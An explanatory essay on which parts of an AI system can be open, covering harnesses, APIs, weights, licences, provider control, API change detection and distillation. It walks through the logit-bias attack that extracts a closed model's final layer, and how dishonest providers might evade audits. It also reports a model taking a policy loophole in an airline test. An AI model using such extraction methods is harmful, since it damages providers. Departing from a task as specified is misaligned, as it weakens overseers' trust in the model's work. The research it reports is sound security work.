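# Open weights, open interfaces, open code and open evaluation environments: why openness of AI systems is not a single condition

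## The parts of an AI system that can be opened or closed

An AI system is open to the extent that people outside the organisation that built it can use it and can obtain, inspect and change its parts. A developer can publish some parts and keep others secret. OpenAI, for example, gives away the program that turns its models into coding assistants but keeps most of the models on its own servers. Journalists, companies and legislators commonly sort whole systems into "open" and "closed", as they do with ordinary software, but these labels don't show which parts are available.

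Most disputes about openness concern the model. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large amount of text. The model only computes outputs, so other software has to feed it text, carry out any actions its output calls for and return the results.

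### One request, from start to finish

A coding agent is a model equipped to run commands and edit files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how a request passes through one such agent, OpenAI's command-line tool Codex CLI. In the paper's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces a project to new readers. The request first reaches the harness, the program that gives the model tools, manages its memory and feeds results back to it. In this case, the harness runs on the user's own computer.

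The harness turns the user's sentence into a much longer input. It adds standing instructions for the model and a list of tools, including one that runs shell commands and one that searches the web. It also adds a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. The user's sentence comes last.

The harness then sends everything to a public interface, in this case OpenAI's Responses API (application programming interface). A public interface is an app or API that lets outsiders send inputs to a model running on the provider's machines. The user's side determines the instructions and tools, while OpenAI's server sets their order and adds a system message, the kind of text to which the model should give the most weight.

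Deployment code is the software behind the interface that loads the model's weights and produces outputs. It splits the input text into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words), runs the calculation, and converts the resulting tokens back into text. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and enough hardware. A user of the hosted service receives neither the weights nor the deployment code.

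The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model first requests a command that displays the README. The harness runs that command on the user's machine, appends the result to the earlier input and queries the model again. An agent may go through hundreds of such rounds before it produces its final message. By then it has usually changed something in its software environment (the files, programs and network connections it can reach), and an edited file matters more to the user than the message reporting the edit.

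Users can inspect every line of this openly published harness, but they cannot read everything it handles. Along with a tool call, the API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends the encrypted reasoning back on the next round, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from it.

In daily use, the user judges whether the diagram is good. In a test, a scorer, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that must fix a login system that admits people who leave the password field empty. One scorer runs tests to check whether the repaired system rejects an empty password. Another, itself a language model, can rate the quality of the code against written criteria. The tasks, the software setting in which a model attempts them and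 the scorer together form an evaluation environment. Test makers sometimes keep some of the tasks private, as a held-out set, so that developers cannot train models on them.

Scorers can check an agent's results, the record of its attempt, or both. For a flight-booking task, Anthropic counts the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports. Scoring can also go wrong. In one airline test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed the task as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy, although its solution served the customer better. Scores also reflect the model and harness working together, not the weights alone, so anyone who wants to check a published result needs to know which harness was used.

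Two further parts, training code and training data, are used to create the model before it handles any requests. Training code is the software, with its settings, that prepares the data and trains the model. Training data is the text and other material the model learns from. Developers can later fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, but they need its weights or a provider willing to do it for them.

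Some inventories are longer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, distinguishes four kinds of dataset, seven kinds of code and four kinds of weights, and also includes user interfaces, usage logs and hardware. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) lists safety filters and the records a system generates in operation as separate components. Some of these finer divisions matter in practice. For example, a developer that publishes the code that runs a model but withholds the code that trained it can still announce that "the code is open".

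### Why one answer was enough for ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, which a computer can execute but people can barely read. Anyone with the source code can find the line responsible for a fault, change it and recompile the program, while someone with only the binary can run the program but must wait for its maker to fix it. Source code was therefore the main means of control, as Nobel and colleagues argue, and whether it was publicly available was enough to distinguish Linux from Windows.

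The free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s built a set of rights on this fact. The Indian magazine Down To Earth lists them as the freedoms to run a program, to study and modify it, to distribute copies, and to distribute modified copies. Users can run a program and distribute copies with only the binary, but they need the source to study and modify it. A person with the source and a suitable licence has all four freedoms.

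Open source has always depended on the licence as well as on access to source code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition*, the standard reference for the term, states this at the start and then sets requirements for the terms of distribution. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* also requires the source to be in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program, which excludes deliberately obscured code and the intermediate output of a translator.

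Some companies publish their source code under licences that restrict what others may do with it. Nobel and colleagues name the database companies MongoDB and Elastic among those that have adopted such "source-available" licences, which fall outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Ordinary software therefore also had a middle level between open and closed. People disagreed about the licence terms, but everyone involved knew that the terms applied to the source code.

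### What counts as the source of a model

People disagree about what there is to open in an AI system. Training code, not a programmer, sets a model's weights, adjusting them in small steps until the model fits the data. The result is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A programmer can point to the line in a login system's source code that rejects empty passwords, but a model that has learned to write such a line has no corresponding entry to look up and edit. If part of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to its use, Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove that information short of retraining.

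Some people hold that a model's training data is its source. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reasons in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that training data is what programs a neural network. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* supports this view with a thought experiment. If every binary of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, vanished, anyone with the source code could compile a working copy at once. If every copy of the weights of Llama, Meta's family of models, vanished, outsiders could not rebuild them, because they have neither the data nor the code that made them.

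The other camp starts from the phrase about the preferred form for making modifications. People who want to change a model nearly always fine-tune its existing weights. Retraining from scratch costs far more and produces a different model. On this view, "source" requires only weights under a free licence and the code to run and fine-tune them. Opponents compare the weights to a compiled binary, which does not become source code because it was expensive to compile.

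Both arguments are valid within limits, because they concern different uses of a source. In ordinary software, people use the same source code to understand, edit and rebuild a program. Developers can edit a model using its weights, but to rebuild it they need the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Neither the weights nor the data and training code explain the model's behaviour the way a line of code explains a program's. Nobel and colleagues observe that even complete access to the architecture and training scripts does not let a reader predict what the system will do. A rule that requires only "the source" therefore does not specify which of these materials it covers.

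According to the Open Source Initiative, a release of weights alone leaves out the training code, the training dataset and a full account of what the dataset contained, so outsiders cannot replicate or properly audit the training. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the commentator Gary Marcus grants that people can run such models and train them further, but thinks they offer few of the advantages of open source. His criticism is fair with regard to transparency, but it undervalues the ability to run a model on one's own computer without a provider's permission and without sending the provider any files, which an interface cannot offer.

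Current terms reflect these differences unevenly. "Open weights" are weights that anyone may download, with the code to run them, under a licence that does not restrict their use. If the licence does restrict use, the accurate term is "weights available". "Open source AI" is a contested label, but the main definitions require weights, training code and at least detailed information on the training data.

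### Three questions for each part

The status of any part depends on who can obtain it, what the licence or terms permit, and whether the provider can withdraw it. How widely available a part is often doesn't match how freely it may be used. For example, two developers may post the same kind of file on the same website but grant very different rights over it. Basdevant and colleagues therefore insist on treating the weights as a component and the licence as an attribute of that component.

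A provider can alter or shut down a public interface at any time, for one customer or for everybody. It can also stop distributing a file, or put the next version under a stricter licence, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Nobel and colleagues make this point about weights and acknowledge that it also holds for published source code. Their further claim that weights, unlike software, cannot simply be "patched" is too strong. A developer can fine-tune a model and publish the corrected weights, and Basdevant and colleagues mention efforts to let outside contributors submit patches to a model. However, the developer cannot make people replace the old copy.

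A part is open when anyone can obtain it, the terms allow use, modification and redistribution for any purpose, and the provider cannot take it back. It is closed when the public can neither obtain it nor use it. Anything in between is restricted, whether by an approval procedure, the licence or the provider's power to end access. Formal schemes such as the Open Source AI Definition and the G7 typology use different boundaries. Under the strict definition used here, even a public interface with hundreds of millions of users is restricted, because it runs on someone else's machines and the provider can end access. People who call an interface open usually mean that anyone may sign up for it, which concerns only the first of the three conditions for openness.

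An openness profile lists which components of one system are open, restricted or closed on one date. The date matters because providers change their terms. The system also needs to be named precisely, because the same code can run with different models. For example, OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use, and lets people connect it to the company's models with a ChatGPT account or an API key. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that Codex CLI works with any model behind a compatible interface. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Running GPT-OSS with Codex CLI* how to pair it with gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight models, on a local computer.

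| Component | Codex CLI with GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's servers, January 2026 | Codex CLI with gpt-oss-120b on the user's machine, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Restricted: requires an account or key, and OpenAI can end access | Not needed |
| Weights | Closed | Open: Apache 2.0 |
| Deployment code | Closed | Open, for example with Ollama |
| Training code | Closed | Closed |
| Training data | Closed | Closed |
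| Harness | Open: Apache 2.0 | Open: Apache 2.0 |
| Evaluation environment | Differs from test to test | Differs from test to test |

The harness is the same program in both columns. Pointing it at a different model changes the entries for interface, weights and deployment code, but the training code and data remain as closed as before. Codex CLI is open source in either case, but that does not determine how open the model behind it is.

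### A short history of release practices

Developers have moved between these arrangements more than once. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 with weights and deployment code, under a licence that, as Down To Earth notes, ruled out commercial reuse. At first Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but unauthorised copies were circulating online within about a week. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with the two gpt-oss models. The larger one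 runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Vaughan. The downloadable models of 2026 are far bigger. The largest as of July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about eighteen such processors, so most people who can download Kimi K3 have no machine that can run it.

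## Public interfaces: what they allow and who controls them

Most people use the largest models through a public interface, even when anyone can download the weights. They get the outputs without buying the hardware, but whoever runs the server controls nearly everything else.

### The path of an API call

A customer first opens an account, accepts the provider's terms of service and receives a key, a secret string sent with every request to identify the account to bill. The terms usually prohibit customers from using outputs to train a competing model. Some also exclude whole countries, partly because governments restrict foreign access. The account can also determine which models a customer may call. OpenAI, for example, runs a programme called Daybreak for security specialists it has approved. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 5 November 2026 refers developers to the Daybreak setup before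 they send a first request to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software vulnerabilities and checking repairs.

An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise prohibited requests, may check each request and block it before it reaches the model. The server then adds system instructions, which the customer normally cannot see. These can change what the model writes while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

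Next, routing software picks a server that holds the requested model. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic, including requests routed to misconfigured servers, degraded the company's responses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

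An output filter may check the reply before the customer gets it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system with both input and output filters. Its output filter scores text as the model produces it and can stop a reply partway through. In Anthropic's automated tests on 10,000 attack prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed rose by 23.7%.

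The customer receives text and a count of the tokens to pay for. A refusal may come from the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter, and the customer can seldom tell which from the wording. Someone who tests a model through an API is therefore testing the provider's whole service.

### What the provider returns and what it keeps

Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. An API can return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, known as logprobs. A user can see from these how close the model came to choosing a different token. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every model on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers. Of the 710 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. They gave between 5 and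 20 values per token, though vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of tokens or more.

Providers may also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI, for example, encrypts it for Codex CLI. This can happen with open-weight models too. Anyone can run gpt-oss on their own hardware and read everything it writes, but Chauvin and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock service withheld the reasoning of both gpt-oss models from its API responses.

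Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without handing over its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a modified version on its own servers, and the customer calls that version through the API. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

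A customer who wants consistent behaviour can request a fixed version by its date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Names that end in "latest" point to whatever version the provider currently prefers. The provider promises not to change the weights of a dated version, but the customer cannot inspect them, and the promise doesn't necessarily cover the filters or the software that runs the model.

### Open services and open specifications

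People call an interface "open" when the public may use the service behind it, and also when its specification is public and anyone may write software that follows it. These are separate properties. OpenAI's API is a service that anyone in a supported country can sign up for, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification that doesn't itself give anyone access to a model.

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The protocol defines the messages a harness uses to list a tool server's tools, call one of them and receive the result. Connecting five harnesses to ten services can take fifty separate connectors without a shared protocol, but takes fifteen implementations with MCP, because each harness and each service implements the protocol once.

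OpenAI's request format became a common specification because other developers copied it. Ollama and vLLM, two programs that run downloaded weights, accept requests in that format, so a developer can often switch from OpenAI to another model by changing the address, key and model name. Other implementations of the format don't always support every feature, and OpenAI can change its own format without consulting anyone. A shared format still makes it easier to leave a provider, which matters because the provider can end a developer's access at any time.

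### How providers end or restrict access

Most customers lose access to a model because the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It can retire preview models with two weeks' notice. On 11 June 2026, when GPT-5 was ten months old, the company announced that it would remove GPT-5 and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, from the standard API on 11 December. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, but everyone else has to switch to another model, and outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments they ran on the old one.

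When a provider retires a model, it may redirect requests to a newer one instead of returning an error. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar compiled from the providers' own pages, Google planned to do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 December 2026. Programs that call the old names would keep working, but their answers, response times and costs would change.

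Providers can also cut off a single customer. Cursor is a code editor that offers its users models from several companies, and OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI justified the decision by citing what it described as earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's businesses, including xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed. OpenAI was not a neutral judge of those breaches, because Musk had sued it and lost that May.

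OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff but extended the deadline when 12 November came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Even under the original plan, Constantin notes, developers who lost access through Cursor's contract could have connected the editor to OpenAI with their own API keys at standard prices.

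OpenAI gave different customers different amounts of access to GPT-6 Astra from the start. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed the model as OpenAI's first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow over the coming days. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak, which had had two tiers since August. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders general-purpose models for most security work, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The December agreement with SpaceX extended Astra to more developers and businesses. A company that publishes weights cannot stage access this way, because the same capabilities become available to everyone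 on the same day.

### Checking whether an API still serves the same model

Customers notice when a provider retires a model, but a provider can also change a model without telling them. It might fine-tune the model to block a newly discovered attack, or save money by quantising it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Outsiders have to infer such changes from the outputs.

Early attempts compared answers to test questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. However, they compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Repeated testing is also expensive. DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

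In *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues describe a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. They send the letter "x", request a single token in reply and record the log probabilities (logprobs) of the candidate tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the mix affects its rounding. The method therefore averages each token's logprob over two successive sets of 24 samples and measures the mean distance between the two sets of averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning in experiments on models the researchers had altered themselves. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year.

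They then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They counted a shift only if it exceeded the endpoint's recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. Without the providers' records, they could not confirm any of the changes or tell whether a new model or new hardware had caused them. xAI and the hosting company Fireworks did not answer their questions. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

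Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because these models made up most of the sample. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for the other three changes and about a quarter of the observation time. None of the three was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. After adjusting for observation time, suspected changes were still about four times as frequent for open-weight models, at roughly 1.1 per endpoint per year against 0.3. A company that hosts an open-weight model can alter the copy it serves, even though copies that others have already downloaded stay the same.

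Tests of this kind also depend on the provider's cooperation. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out the one-token request there, but it still worked on OpenAI's own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection*, by Chauvin and colleagues, presents a method that needs no logprobs. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model chooses a less likely token. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is its score and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, unless two tokens tie for the top score. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts that produce such a tie.

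If two tokens both score exactly 5, each appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one score to 5.001. At a temperature of 1, the odds move only to about 1.001 to 1, a shift that would take an enormous number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.0001, they become exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring token almost never appears. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in the servers' calculations make them common enough that border inputs, which produce such ties, turned up on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

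The test looks for a token that used to appear and no longer does. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all return the same one a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore combined several prompts and counted a change only if results were stable for at least four days before and after it. They queried 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them: on 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

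These methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they cannot detect a provider that served the wrong model from the start. If the weights are open, an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its outputs with the endpoint's. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, first posted in 2024, used this approach and found that 11 of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models had output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta released. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that ranks each API response among responses from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

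A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because honest providers run the same weights with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this variation. The test kept to its target false-alarm rate on all 26 endpoints that served the right model in an ordinary way. When another model supplied 10% of the responses, it detected the substitution after a few hundred requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses mixing in a small share of another model's responses as one way to evade detection. A dishonest provider might also recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

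Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, but auditors can compare a reseller's service with the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that promise access to models such as GPT-5 to people who can't use the official service because of prices, payment barriers or regional restrictions. The shadow APIs often behaved differently from the official service. Some endpoints also had output patterns consistent with a false claim about the model, which is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof.

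### What outputs reveal about closed weights

Outputs also carry information about the weights themselves. In its last step, a language model takes an internal list of numbers *h*, called the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights *W* to get the scores *z* for all the tokens in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

Some models also add a constant to each score, but this makes little difference here. The length of *h* is the model's width, one of the main measures of its size. Developers of closed models often keep the width secret.

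For each prompt, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,048 produces a list of 50,000 scores. This list is always a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of the model's output matrix, *W*. An attacker can collect the lists for 3,000 prompts as the columns of a table and calculate its rank, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank reaches 2,048 and stays there however many prompts the attacker adds, which reveals the width. In practice, rounding errors raise the measured rank, so the attacker calculates how much the scores vary in each independent direction and counts the directions before the variation drops to almost nothing. Those directions also reveal *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation.

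APIs return only a few logprobs, but the attacker can get the full list from some of them by using logit bias, a feature that lets customers add a bonus to the score of any chosen token. A large bonus pushes the token into the top few, so the API returns its logprob. The attacker compares this logprob with that of a reference token in the same reply, subtracts the bonus, and repeats the process for the next token.

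Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. After the researchers informed them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only the final layer and gave no way to run the model independently.

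### Distillation

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The competitor writes a large number of prompts, collects the teacher's replies and trains the student to predict them token by token. The text of the replies is enough, but if the API returns probabilities, the student can also learn from those of tokens the teacher didn't choose. The student can have a different size and design from the teacher. It copies the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompt in the collection, and may do much worse on others.

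Written reasoning is especially useful for this purpose because it shows the steps that lead to an answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check the attributions because they have no access to the logs.

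Others replied that distillation is ordinary practice. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued this in his newsletter Interconnects. Anthropic partly conceded the point in its own post, writing that laboratories routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies have also used their rivals' outputs. In its notice about Cursor, OpenAI cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service, and linked to a Forbes report that he had admitted to distillation. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms contain similar rules.

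The reply is right about the technique, but it doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about false accounts and broken terms. A company can distil its own model, or a model whose licence permits it, without using false accounts or breaking terms. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the Chinese developers gained. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, and nobody outside the three companies can compare their models with versions trained without Claude's outputs.

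Once a provider detects distillation, it can close the accounts and sue for breach of contract, but it cannot retrieve the replies or remove their effect from the model trained on them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published the weights of leading models, so anything those models learned from Claude is now in files that Anthropic cannot withdraw.

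## Downloadable weights: what they allow and what they leave hidden

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on machines the developer does not control. They need no account or key, and no provider can filter their requests or cut them off. However, running the model takes a lot of memory, and they can learn little from the weights about how the developer made it.

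### The files in a release

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Nearly all of the download consists of parameter files, which contain tables of numbers, each labelled with the part of the model it belongs to. A small configuration file gives the model's dimensions, which the deployment code needs to put the tables together. The tokenizer, another small file, maps pieces of text to token numbers. If a user paired the weights with another model's tokenizer, the token numbers would stand for the wrong pieces of text and the output would be gibberish.

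A release normally also includes a licence and a model card, which documents the model. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, describes its April 2026 model MiMo-V2.5-Pro as "fully open-sourced", but it lists only the weights, the tokenizer and the model card. The weights come in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a finished version, trained further to follow instructions and use tools. People who plan to do their own training often start from a base version.

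The weight files cannot be run until a deployment program supports the model's design. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, vLLM's installation instructions for the model of that name, warned that the stable version of vLLM could not yet run it. Users also need to know how to format a conversation. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for its largest model, each new request must include the reasoning from the model's earlier replies, because Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that kept it. Someone who left the reasoning out would have the right weights but would be giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

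Moonshot released more deployment software than most developers do. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists fast routines for part of the model's calculation, a library that passes data between processors, and tools for running many agents at once.

### How much memory the weights need

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the memory of its accelerators, the processors that do the calculation. The amount is simple to work out:

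memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi stores most of them at 8 bits, or one byte, each, so the weights take up about 1.02 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least eight of them (1,128 gigabytes), the number vLLM lists as required. That leaves about 100 gigabytes for everything else, including intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress.

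At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from layers that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

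Both models use only a small share of their parameters to process each token. These "active" parameters number 42 billion in MiMo-V2.5-Pro and 104 billion in Kimi K3. Their design, called mixture of experts, splits most layers into many small blocks called experts. In each of these layers of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a component called the router selects 8 of 384 experts for each token, and the model skips the rest. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro needs about 84 billion operations per token. It would need about 2 trillion if it used all its parameters.

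The memory requirement does not shrink, because the next token may need different experts. If the router chose at random, 100 tokens would involve about 88% of the experts in a layer, and 200 tokens about 98%. Real routers use some experts more than others, but developers usually train them to spread the work fairly evenly. A user could keep the experts on a disk and load them as needed, but loading all 42 gigabytes of active parameters at 10 gigabytes a second would take about four seconds per token.

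Holders can reduce the memory required by quantising the weights further. At 4 bits, MiMo-V2.5-Pro would fit on four H200s instead of eight. The rounding introduces errors, which tend to grow as the number of bits falls. Moonshot limited their effect in K3 by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model could adjust to it. Because K3 is already quantised, its holders have less room to compress it further.

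### What holders can do with the weights

Holders of the weights can run the model without showing their data to anyone. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that some companies won't send sensitive data outside their own systems, least of all to a Chinese provider. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* warns that users might not know whether a downloaded model "phones home" with their data. The weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software that loads them can, and so can a harness that runs the commands the model writes. A company can rule out this danger by running the model on machines without internet access, which an API customer cannot do.

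Most users of the largest models will still rely on someone else's servers. Analysts expect few organisations to run Kimi K3 themselves because of the computing costs, according to Outlook Business. Downloadable weights let everyone else choose between hosts. Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights.

Fine-tuning requires even more memory than running a model. Common training methods keep about 16 bytes for each parameter, because they store the direction of each adjustment and running averages of past ones alongside the weight. For a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, that is about 16 terabytes. Most people therefore leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. Where the model has a table *W* of 7,168 by 7,168 numbers, they use

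*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 7,168 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 7,168 columns. *W* contains about 51 million numbers, but *A* and *B* together have only about 229,000, or 0.45% as many. This technique, low-rank adaptation, works well when the new task calls for a modest change in behaviour. Companies with larger budgets go further. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor used a Kimi model to help build Composer 2, its coding agent.

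Researchers can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. For each token, Kimi K3 passes a list of 7,168 numbers through 93 layers. A researcher might collect these lists for true and false statements and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher can alter the lists partway through the model's calculation and see whether its answer changes. An API that returns only text doesn't let researchers record or alter activations.

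Finally, a downloaded model doesn't expire. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 for removal from its standard API sixteen months after launch, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss the month GPT-5 launched can keep using it as long as they have hardware and software that run it. They can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, though they have to do their own maintenance.

### What the weights do not show

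A model's weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. Training adjusts the same parameters over trillions of tokens, and the final values don't show which document caused which change. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is good evidence that the passage was in its training data. If the model fails to reproduce a passage, that is almost no evidence that the passage was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

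Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can learn from a model's weights about how it was trained. Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 partly by distillation from American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The accusation is no easier to settle now that anyone can download all 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder treats K3's weaker results in mathematics and hacking as a possible sign of distillation, but a model could be weak in those subjects for many other reasons.

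The training method is equally hidden unless the developer describes it. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report with K3, and readers have to trust its account. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, which nobody could have learned from the weights.

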